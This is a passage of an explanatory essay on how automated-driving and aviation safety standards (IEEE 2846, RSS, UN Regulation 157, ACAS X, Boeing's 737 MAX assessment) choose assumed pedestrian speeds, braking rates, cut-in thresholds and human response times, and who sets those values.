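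If the car is farther away than that when the person sets off, it can stop in time. If it is closer, it can only avoid hitting the person by getting past first. The worst place to be is just inside the stopping distance. Covering that distance at a steady speed takes ρ + u/(2·b) seconds, which must be no more than T. Rearranged, this gives the highest safe speed:

u = 2·b·(T − ρ)

The working group also published a review of thirty technical documents on how road users move, and the overview reproduces some of the review's pedestrian speeds. The next table shows the formula's results for five of these speeds, assuming the car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

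| Assumed top speed of the pedestrian | What the figure measures | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Average at a crosswalk without signals | 2.0 s | 65 km/h |
| 1.8 m/s | Fastest walk in a laboratory | 1.7 s | 50 km/h |
| 4.0 m/s | Fastest jog in a laboratory | 0.75 s | 11 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s | Fastest jaywalker in one study | 0.65 s | 7 km/h |
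| 12.4 m/s | Fastest running jaywalker in the review | 0.24 s | None |

A car can pass pedestrians at an ordinary city speed if its developer assumes that they walk, but it has to crawl past everyone standing at the kerb if the developer assumes that they may run for a bus. If the developer assumes that they may run at about the top speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt, no car could meet the resulting requirement, because the runner would arrive before the car had begun to respond.

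The car's safe speed also depends on the other limits in the scenario. Each extra tenth of a second the person needs to react or to turn towards the road raises it by about 4 km/h. A real car would also watch for signs that someone was about to cross, and the calculation leaves out people who run into the car's side.

Weast gave Fierce Electronics a similar figure, saying that perfect safety would mean limiting automated cars to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) or less, or keeping them off the road. Few people would want that, but the range between 7 and 50 km/h is wide, and the standard leaves the choice within it to others. One company could assume that a pedestrian moves at 1.8 metres per second and another could assume 4.0. Both could say they had considered the pedestrian's speed, provided each could defend its figure as reasonably foreseeable.

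### Regulators and the missing values

Weast wanted governments to fill in the values. In an interview for IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, he compared the task to setting speed limits, which regulators choose for each road to represent an acceptable risk. The comparison is apt in that a speed limit is public and an identifiable authority answers for it. It is weaker in that pedestrians, unlike drivers, don't know the assumed walking speed and so can't choose to keep to it. A regulator who set that speed at 1.8 metres per second would be deciding that the guarantee need not cover people who run.

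In January 2022 the working group knew of only two such assumptions in regulation anywhere. Germany's rules allow an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. The most cautious RSS gap in the previous section was 111 metres with Intel's value of 8, and would be about 123 metres with Germany's. The other assumption came from United Nations rules on automated lane keeping, which class braking by the automated car at more than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. The group treated this as a statement about what is foreseeable, but on its face it concerns only the automated car's own braking.

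Neither number came from IEEE 2846, which had not yet been published. The group's status reports from then until May 2026 mention no regulator that has since adopted values for the list.

In the United States, policy was part of the obstacle. In Nextgov's *Autonomous Vehicle Standards Don't Have to Reinvent the Wheel* (2021), Weast urged NHTSA to build on the standard. Vincent pointed out that a 1995 law tells federal agencies to use standards from bodies such as IEEE, so NHTSA could write this one into its binding safety rules. But the agency had just called performance standards for automated driving premature and years away. Vincent also saw that even if NHTSA adopted the standard, somebody would still have to agree on the parameters.

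### Methods for finding values

The working group's next two projects also left the values open. Amendment 2846a-2025, led by an engineer from the parts supplier Denso, adds lane changes, merging lanes and more types of road user, with guidance on combining simple scenarios into complicated ones. It was due in early 2024, and the group listed it as published in May 2026.

IEEE 3321-2024, led by an engineer from Waymo, comes closer to specifying numerical values. It is a recommended practice, which in IEEE's system means advice rather than a requirement. It covers how to decide which scenario applies and which road users matter in it, how to update the assumptions as the situation changes, and how to find and check values. A developer can check a value by putting it into the driving model and comparing the model's behavior with a performance target.

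This is a sensible way to catch a value that makes the car drive badly. It resembles what Intel's developers did when they worked backwards from half a metre of space between lanes. It also has the same weakness, because a developer can get a convenient assumption by choosing the target that produces it. An outside check would need evidence about how people actually move.

In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to set limits on how other road users are assumed to move. They applied the standard's method to drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The almost three hours of video showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found every occurrence of four scenarios, and recorded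 how the other road users moved. The largest value recorded in each scenario became the limit.

In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the front vehicle never braked harder than 2.0 metres per second squared, a quarter of Intel's figure. If a developer used that value as the front car's maximum braking in the RSS formula, for two cars at 50 km/h with a one-second response and the other cautious values from the previous section, the safe distance would shrink from 39 metres to about 3. The proof would also no longer apply, because it requires that the front car can brake harder than the rear one.

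Unsurprisingly, nobody made an emergency stop during those three hours. But 328 cases are weak evidence of how hard the braking could be in the next one. If the next case is like the others, there is a one in 329 chance that it involves harder braking than all of them, which is far too high for a safety guarantee.

For pedestrians, the same method gave a maximum speed that was too high to use. The fastest of 1,464 people crossing the road reached 8.24 metres per second, or 30 km/h. In the kerb example, that person would reach the car's path in 0.36 seconds, so no driving speed would be safe. One runner or one tracking error can set the maximum for everyone. The limit on turning was too low, since at 4.4 degrees per second a pedestrian would need about twenty seconds to make a right-angle turn.

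Certad and colleagues warn that some of their samples are too small, including one with only three pedestrians, and they planned to analyse more recordings. More data would make the extremes depend less on chance, but a longer recording can only raise the maximum. A usable limit needs a cutoff, such as the speed that all but one in ten thousand pedestrians stay below. Whoever chooses the cutoff decides how many people the guarantee may leave out, as with the hand-speed constant for stamping presses.

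### Whether developers should write the list

The strongest point in favour of IEEE's procedure is that competitors with patents at stake agreed on a common list of assumptions. Engineers who build driving software know which assumptions it depends on, and a regulator working alone might have missed the rate at which a pedestrian turns. The list is also neutral in practice, since the group published a paper in 2023 that applied it to three different safety models. The group finished its work in a little over two years, while NHTSA was still describing its own standards as years away.

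Even without numbers, a list of assumptions can prevent a serious kind of mistake. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road away from a crosswalk. In Vincent's account, the software detected an object in time to brake but did not treat it as a person, because it was not at a crosswalk. A developer who has to write down how pedestrians might cross is more likely to notice such a gap. But IEEE 2846 might not have prevented this mistake, because its crossing scenario, as the 2022 overview describes it, concerns people in or near a crosswalk, and the standard excludes perception errors such as failing to recognise a person.

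The case against the procedure is that companies wrote the minimum requirements they would later have to meet. There is no public evidence that they weakened those requirements, but so few minutes are available that such evidence would be unlikely to surface. The record does show that the project became easier to agree on as it went along. It began with a complete driving model, and the proposal at the first meeting still covered both assumptions and parameters. The final text includes the assumptions but no values for the parameters, on which cautious and bold companies would have disagreed most. Leaving the values to regulators was defensible for a committee with no pedestrians' group or road regulator among its members, but the choice would be more convincing if regulators had taken up the task.

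The public also has to pay to see the list. IEEE (2022) is 59 pages long and costs 80 dollars, although the two companion papers are free. A carmaker can easily afford that, but Vincent argued that safety standards have to be open to the public so that anyone can criticise them. Even a buyer would not learn how fast a robotaxi developer assumes a child will run, because each developer chooses that figure and nothing in the standard's published scope requires the developer to disclose it.

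## How UN regulators set numbers for automated lane keeping

IEEE 2846 left its numbers to regulators. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, had already set some in UN Regulation 157. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle for long periods without driver input. Drivers may use these systems only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated.

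The regulation's main rules have the same structure as a formal guarantee. The system must avoid a collision as long as other people behave within stated limits, and governments had to agree on those limits. The regulation does not require a mathematical proof. Instead, the manufacturer explains to an approval authority why the system is safe, and the authority checks the explanation with documents, track tests and drives on public roads.

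### Who proposed the numbers

The UN negotiators left a much fuller public record than the IEEE group. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an online index of their working papers, lists 118 documents for 2020 and names the submitters of most of them. The named submitters of papers on gaps, braking rates and cut-ins were governments, public research institutes and two industry associations, OICA (carmakers) and CLEPA (European parts suppliers).

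A cut-in happens when a vehicle from the next lane moves into the space ahead of the automated car. If it moves in too close, no car could avoid a collision, so regulators had to separate the cut-ins a system must handle from those it may fail to handle. On 21 January 2020, OICA and CLEPA submitted feedback on the draft's deceleration thresholds. Japan proposed its own performance thresholds for the cut-in test on 23 January, and the industry associations proposed performance requirements on 24 January. In February, Germany's *ALKS* (2020) gave the reasons for its cut-in requirements, and OICA submitted a paper on the same question two days later.

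The report of that week's meeting, published with OICA's *Analysis of requirements for lane changes in Minimal Risk or Emergency Maneuvers* (2020), lists the terms of the cut-in formula as unresolved but does not record which values each side wanted. The group's secretary wrote two more drafts during the week to help delegates agree. OICA, supported by Britain, also asked delegates to let a car change lanes in an emergency, but the others would not agree without detailed rules for doing so.

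Japanese researchers had been gathering evidence about human drivers. Slides from SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme on automated driving, describe a driving-simulator experiment in which another car cut in with a speed difference of 30 km/h. The other car took 3.4 seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways, and the researchers varied how late it started to move over. They compared the drivers' responses with those of an automatic emergency braking system and planned to derive safety criteria for automated cars from human performance.

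Other numbers came from existing law. According to a 2021 meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, Korea's expert said that the time gaps between vehicles came from traffic rules and the reference braking rates from the UN regulation on car brakes. Values that governments already accept are easier to agree on. A brake regulation is also a reasonable guide to how hard the automated car itself can stop. But legislators wrote the traffic rules for human drivers, whose response times differ from a machine's.

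In remarks on the braking rates recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, France's expert also noted that the experts had not discussed speeds, decelerations or tyre performance. Owners replace their tyres, sometimes with winter ones, so a car may not stop as well after a few years as it did at approval.

The regulation passed in 2020 with 42 countries in favour, none against and one abstaining (GlobalAutoRegs, 2020). It took effect in January 2021 and limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted its use to traffic jams.

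### From 60 to 130 km/h

In September 2020, before the first version was in force, Germany proposed raising the limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h and adding rules for changing lanes. China, the European Commission and nine European and Asian governments broadly supported the proposal. Switzerland objected that it was already revising its traffic law around the 60 km/h limit. Japan, Canada and the United States withheld support and pointed to the forum's agreed work plan.

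A special interest group then spent 2021 on the amendment. The European Commission proposed a different way to assess the systems' performance early that year, and OICA and CLEPA submitted observations on it in April. At the end of June, the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, presented a new model of a careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the two associations replied on 8 July with *Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model* and a second paper on the decelerations they considered feasible.

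The working party sent the higher speed and the lane-change rules forward in January 2022 for a vote in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The amended text took effect in January 2023. It contains Germany's 130 km/h and the Joint Research Centre's driver model, but also keeps an older driver model.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, sets conditions for the higher speed. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place when the driver fails to take over. The manufacturer must also base the system's top speed on the forward range of its sensors. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h and almost 150 metres from 130 km/h.

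### Which cut-ins the system must handle

The cut-in rule uses the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. Suppose the automated car is approaching the other vehicle at a closing speed of v metres per second. If it takes 0.35 seconds to respond, it closes 0.35·v metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it then needs another v²/(2·6) metres to match the other vehicle's speed. Adding the two distances and dividing by v gives the shortest time to collision from which it can avoid a crash:

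T = v/(2·6) + 0.35

The regulation requires the system to avoid every cut-in with a time to collision longer than a threshold, T. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, T is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres.

The measurement starts when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then and the vehicle holds a steady speed. The rule therefore doesn't cover a driver who swerves in faster than that, or who cuts in and then brakes. In those cases the system must still try to reduce the danger and must not switch itself off, but UNECE accepts that it may not avoid the crash.

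The braking rate of 6 metres per second squared suits cars better than lorries. The first version covered only passenger cars, because the drafters wanted to finish on time. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) summarises an industry proposal to include lorries and buses, using the 5 metres per second squared that their own brake regulation requires. That rate would raise the threshold at 10 metres per second from 1.18 to 1.35 seconds. The 2023 text covers heavy vehicles and requires them to keep longer gaps, but its cut-in formula has a single braking rate of 6 metres per second squared.

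The regulation also includes a walking speed. Although pedestrians are not allowed on these roads, a system travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting one who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system only has to reduce the potential for a collision. The walking speed of 5 km/h is 1.4 metres per second, slightly below the average crosswalk speed of 1.5 metres per second in the review that accompanied IEEE 2846.

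### Two simulated careful drivers

The formula covers only one kind of emergency. More generally, the regulation forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", where preventable means that a competent and careful human driver could avoid them. An annex specifies a reference driver model that simulates this driver, and an automated car must avoid any crash that the simulated driver avoids.

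The annex contains two such models. Both also cover cases where the car ahead brakes suddenly or leaves the lane, revealing an obstacle. The next table compares their values for a cut-in with the formula's.

| | Cut-in formula | First driver model | Second driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the response | Tyre 0.3 m past the lane marking | Other vehicle 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | Other vehicle moving over, with a risk of collision |
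| Delay before braking | 0.35 s | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 6 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g) | 6 m/s² |
| Time to reach it | None | 0.6 s | About 0.5 s |

The first driver's 0.375 metres allows for vehicles' normal wandering within a lane. This driver is alert by the standard of the braking-study review cited earlier, because the total delay, even with the 0.4 seconds of judgement, is shorter than a surprised driver's.

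At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the first driver covers 11.5 metres of the gap before touching the brake. The driver covers another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres at full braking, and therefore needs a gap of 21 metres, or a time to collision of 2.10 seconds.

That figure can't be compared directly with the formula's 1.18 seconds, because the two measurements start at different moments. The driver starts judging the risk when the other vehicle begins to leave its lane, but the formula's clock starts only once the vehicle is across the line. If the driver's response begins 0.72 seconds before the formula's clock starts, the driver needs another 2.10 − 0.72 = 1.38 seconds, or 13.8 metres. The formula then requires the machine to avoid collisions in cut-ins at 12 or 13 metres, where the careful driver would crash. In a slower cut-in, visible for a full second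 before the clock starts, the driver would need only 1.10 more seconds and would do better than the formula requires.

The first model also has a weakness at high speed. It treats a cut-in as dangerous only once the time to collision has fallen to 2 seconds. A driver who then takes 0.75 seconds to respond has 1.25 seconds left, enough to avoid a crash at closing speeds up to about 52 km/h. Read literally, the model classes a crash at any higher closing speed as unpreventable, however far ahead the other vehicle moved over. While the limit was 60 km/h, this affected only cut-ins by vehicles that were almost stationary. At 130 km/h, it affects cut-ins by any vehicle doing less than about 78 km/h, such as a slow lorry. The annex's worked examples for this model stop at 60 km/h.

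A real driver who saw a slow lorry pulling out 100 metres ahead would start slowing well before the last two seconds. The second model, the Joint Research Centre's Fuzzy Safety Model, is meant to capture this. In fuzzy logic a statement can be partly true, so a gap can be somewhat unsafe and the modelled driver can brake a little. The modelled driver first checks whether the other vehicle will enter the lane before the automated car has passed it. If so, the driver calculates two levels of risk and brakes in proportion to them.

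The first level tests what would happen if the vehicle ahead braked at 7 metres per second squared. Its formula closely resembles the one for the RSS safe distance, but leaves out the assumed acceleration. The second level tests only whether the driver can slow to the other vehicle's speed in time. If the car is doing 60 km/h and a vehicle doing 24 km/h cuts in, the closing speed is again 10 metres per second. The driver begins to slow gently if the gap is under 48 metres, and brakes at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared if it is under about 34 metres. Below 20 metres the driver brakes harder, reaching 6 metres per second squared at about 16 metres. The first driver sees no danger until the gap is down to 20 metres.

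The annex says that "guidance can be taken" from the two models, but it does not say which to follow when their results differ, as they will for cut-ins that a driver can avoid only by slowing down early. A manufacturer whose car failed such a test could point out that the driver in the first model would have crashed too.

### A gap of 26.7 metres

The regulation gives a minimum following distance for each speed up to 60 km/h. The time gap grows from 1 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where it amounts to 26.7 metres for a car. Lorries and buses have to keep 40 metres.

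RSS requires a longer distance than the UN regulation. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an assumed acceleration of 3, weakest braking of 4 and hardest braking by the car ahead of 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives 32.6 metres at 60 km/h. Without the assumed acceleration, it gives 25.7 metres, a metre less than the UN figure. The two figures are close by coincidence if the UN's time gaps came from traffic rules, as Korea's expert said. Still, under these braking assumptions, a system with this response time can keep the UN gap safely as long as it does not accelerate during that half second.

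The regulation separately requires the system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can. At 60 km/h, the first reference driver would need a gap of about 28 metres if that car immediately braked at 1 g, slightly more than the legal minimum. The annex's example gives this driver a two-second gap, or 33 metres, which is enough to stop in time. The shorter legal gap therefore relies on the system reacting faster than the careful human driver. A system that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared would need 17 metres.

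The regulation gives no single value for how hard the car ahead might brake. The rule on following refers to "full braking performance", the first model's example uses 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), and the second model uses 7 metres per second squared. Each figure may suit its own purpose, but a developer who needs a value for b_max could cite the regulation for either 7 or 9.8.

The amendment that more than doubled the permitted speed left following distances above 60 km/h, where the table ends, to the law of the country the system is in. The German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, would give 65 metres at 130 km/h, whereas RSS with the values above requires 114. A car following at 65 metres could still stop behind one that braked at 8 m/s², but it would have to respond within half a second and brake at just over 5 m/s².

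### Testing the reference drivers

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the Joint Research Centre, compares four models for deciding whether a crash was preventable. Two were already in the regulation, and the others were RSS and the Centre's own Fuzzy Safety Model. The researchers applied all four to the regulation's motorway emergencies and then checked the models' classifications against recordings of real traffic.

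According to the researchers, the older UN models and RSS are limited because their simulated drivers either do nothing or brake fully. The Fuzzy Safety Model's driver can slow down early, so far fewer crashes counted as unpreventable. A manufacturer would therefore have to avoid more crashes. The researchers found their own model the most suitable of the four and proposed it for the regulation.

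The result supports the common-sense view that careful drivers anticipate trouble, but it is weaker evidence for the particular numbers. The team was comparing its own model with rival models while its employer, the Commission, was negotiating for that model's adoption. Traffic recordings are also a limited test. If a real driver avoided a crash that a model classified as unpreventable after a cut-in, the model was too pessimistic. But recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few crashes, so they rarely reveal a model that overestimates drivers. Such a model would do well in the comparison and could then set a standard for machines that no careful driver meets.

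A superhuman standard for machines is a target that governments have chosen, and a description of human drivers cannot justify it. Some would still welcome one, and according to the annex, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that a person could not.

Recordings from one country may not suit another, since cut-ins on German and Japanese motorways differ in their typical distances and closing speeds. A driver model fitted to one country's recordings could misclassify which collisions are preventable in the other.

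Japan's carmakers object to a more basic part of the Joint Research Centre's approach. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) limits the safety evaluation to events that are both foreseeable and preventable. Among these, the association wants to test how a car responds once danger has appeared, but not how well it anticipates danger, for example when cargo on a lorry ahead looks likely to fall off. The association argues that companies compete on how well their cars handle such situations, so "uniform evaluation at this stage is not appropriate".

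This argument has some merit. Nobody can list every sign of trouble that a good driver notices, and a crude test might reward a car that brakes at every wobble. But a standard that applies only once danger is present leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. UN Regulation 157 goes further than the association would like. It requires anticipatory behaviour in general terms and includes a driver model that slows early, though manufacturers can choose the other model instead.

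### The global regulation and the British test

In June 2026 the World Forum adopted rules for fully self-driving vehicles. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law. The UN regulation covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

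The UN regulation, which will be number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations notice (2026) reports that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July. Countries had six months from notification to object, and the regulation would count as adopted unless enough of them did.

The new rules rely mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and run a safety management system. A summary of the global technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

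A safety case makes sense for a car that has to cope with junctions, cyclists and roadworks, because nobody could write a formula for every situation. But the manufacturer then proposes and defends its own assumptions, rather than looking up the 0.35 seconds and the 6 metres per second squared in Regulation 157, and an approval authority decides whether to accept them. Two authorities could accept different values for the same kind of road, and the public may not find out what either accepted.

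In meeting records published by GlobalAutoRegs, one delegate described a national regulation that builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. The forum's working party has set up a workshop on putting the rules into practice, with candidates from Canada, France and Japan to chair it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also asked for three more years for the group that wrote the rules. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology". The group that amended Regulation 157 met in April 2026 for the first time since September 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

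Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall than there would be without the vehicles. In 2025 the government planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

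The Act contains no response time or braking rate. Ministers have to consult representatives of business, road users and road-safety groups on the principles, a wider range of people than submitted papers on the UN's cut-in formula. If the principles stay general, officials will have to decide case by case what counts as careful driving. They could use a driver model from Regulation 157, but they would have to choose between one in which the driver sees no danger until two seconds before impact and one in which the driver, in the example above, starts to slow down almost five seconds before impact.

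## How aviation sets human response times

The careful driver in UN Regulation 157 takes 0.75 seconds to start braking. Aircraft designers also have to assume a response time, and usually allow several seconds because a pilot may first have to work out what is wrong. In the proof behind ACAS X, a system that prevents mid-air collisions, the assumed delay is a visible parameter that anyone can change. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed a delay in a safety assessment that involved no proof. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

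### What the ACAS X proof covers

Large airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives the pilot instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began developing it in the 1970s and later started work on a replacement, ACAS X. The new system looks up its advice in a precomputed table. For each combination of positions and speeds, the table contains a score for every possible instruction, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. A near-collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other.

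In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out when this advice is provably safe. The FAA sponsored the research, and the team worked closely with the system's developers. For a single instruction, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they calculated the lowest path that an obedient pilot could fly. They then moved the near-collision zone along that path. An obedient pilot cannot come too close to the other aircraft if it always stays below or to the side of the moving zone. The team used a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that an aircraft never has a near-collision if it receives only instructions that pass this test.

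The theorem assumes that the sensors are perfect, that both aircraft fly straight, and that only the pilot's own aircraft changes its rate of climb. It also assumes that the pilot starts to comply within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity) or more. If ACAS X strengthens an earlier instruction, the theorem assumes that the pilot responds within three seconds and accelerates at a third of g or more.

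Jeannin and colleagues took these figures from the ACAS X specification and cite a 2010 report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The designers of TCAS had already assumed the five seconds and the quarter of g for a pilot's first response. A committee of RTCA, a US standards body that brings together manufacturers, airlines and government agencies, writes the equipment standards for both systems. Keeping the old figures makes sense if pilots train to respond that way, but it also means the new proof rests on a judgement made decades earlier.

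### Five seconds or ten

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from their closest approach, when ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A quarter of g is about 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate. It climbs 39 feet in that time, half of what it would have climbed at the full rate. If the pilot takes δ (delta) seconds to respond, the height gained by the closest approach is

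h = 25·(25 − δ) − 39

A delay of 5 seconds gives about 460 feet of separation, and a delay of 10 seconds gives about 335. Each second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet, so the pilot could wait 19 seconds before it fell close to the 100-foot limit.

This calculation assumes that the pilot flies level until responding, but the proof also allows for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way during the delay at up to a third of g, much as RSS allows for a rear car that is speeding up. After five seconds of this, the aircraft has dropped 134 feet and is descending at more than 3,200 feet per minute. At the closest approach it is still 18 feet below where it started, so the instruction to climb is not provably safe. If the delay is three seconds, the aircraft ends up almost 300 feet above its starting height, and the instruction is safe. In flight, ACAS X reviews the situation every second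 and could order a steeper climb, but in this example the guarantee for the first instruction depends on whether the delay is three seconds or five.

### Fifteen billion questionable entries

The team then checked the advice in a recent version of the table against their safe regions, covering 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. They checked immediate pilot responses and three-second delays, but not the five-second delay that the specification allows after a first instruction.

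With a three-second delay, 15.2 billion entries (2.3%) gave potentially unsafe advice when a provably safe instruction was available. With no delay, 15.6 billion (2.4%) did. The remaining entries include encounters in which no instruction would have been provably safe, and a longer delay probably moves some entries into that group, so the lower count doesn't mean that slower pilots are safer.

In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot did anything, the aircraft would cross altitudes early and be about 1,000 feet apart at their closest. But ACAS X tells the pilot to stop climbing. The aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other one passes within 67 feet. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the two aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving.

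Other cases are less worrying. In one, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,400 knots while the pilot climbs at 10,000 feet per minute, whereas Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, put typical encounters at up to 1,000 knots and 5,000 feet per minute. The 2015 model also assumed that the pilot follows each instruction forever, although ACAS X would often correct itself. The percentages are shares of table entries, which are packed more closely around dangerous positions, so they do not measure the share of flights at risk. The cases were useful as a list for the developers to examine, and some had already led to design changes when the 2015 paper appeared.

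Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. The 2016 paper covers instructions that are safe only if a later instruction corrects them. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity, and treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who may get in each other's way despite good intentions. Anyone who reuses a proof has to check how it models the pilot. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which adapts existing proofs to revised models, starts from the simplest ACAS X theorem, in which the pilot reacts instantly.

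All of these theorems assume that the pilot obeys TCAS, so no choice of response delay makes them cover a pilot who does not. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller.

### Four seconds for a 737 pilot

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when it wasn't too high. The pilot could reverse the movement with switches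 on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. To keep it from restarting, the pilot had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor from the automatic system.

Boeing therefore had to judge how dangerous an unwanted activation would be. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, later reviewed that judgement in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The report lists four assumptions about pilots: that they would readily recognise the fault, need no exceptional skill or strength to counter it, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedures they had memorised.

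Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces this figure to FAA guidance on automatic flight systems. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from a manufacturers' association, explains that under this guidance a test pilot waits at least one second after a fault begins, to represent the time needed to recognise it, and then another one to three seconds before correcting it. The one-second minimum plus the longest reaction time gives four seconds.

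The rule stops test pilots, who know which fault is coming, from correcting it unrealistically fast. But manufacturers seem to have used the rule to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond to a surprise. A panel of international regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, looked for studies that supported the FAA's times and found none. According to GAMA, the panel found evidence against those times. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. Some private pilots in FAA studies took minutes.

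The assumption affected the design through a severity rating. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight "major", the second-lowest of four categories, meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* lists the four-second response as one reason for the rating. At that rating, Boeing did not have to make MCAS compare both sensors, so the pilot was the main protection against a sensor failure.

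Boeing had early evidence that some pilots would be slower. In November 2012 one of its engineers emailed colleagues about simulator trials in which the stabiliser ran away during a steadily tightening turn. One test pilot, helped by a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds, by which time the aircraft's speed was out of control. That pilot rated the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the finding and described four seconds as typical.

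With only two pilots, the trial can't show how long an average airline crew would take to respond, and the turn was outside the normal flight conditions to which the "major" rating applied. But safety assessors have to determine how slow a response the aircraft can survive, and one of these two professional test pilots was too slow.

### One fault or many alarms

Even if the four seconds had been measured well, the figure would have applied only to the conditions of the test. When Boeing's pilots assessed MCAS in the simulator, engineers moved the stabiliser directly. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate a failed sensor because it wanted to study how pilots responded to an unwanted activation, whatever the cause.

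A failed sensor sets off alarms as well as causing an unwanted activation. On both accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the crew also received warnings that the two sets of airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alarms might affect the pilots' response.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS first activated for ten seconds. The crew reversed it, and MCAS started again. It activated more than twenty times in the last six minutes. The crew countered it each time but did not fully reverse the final few activations. They never used the cutout switches. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, used the cutout switches after several activations, and landed safely.

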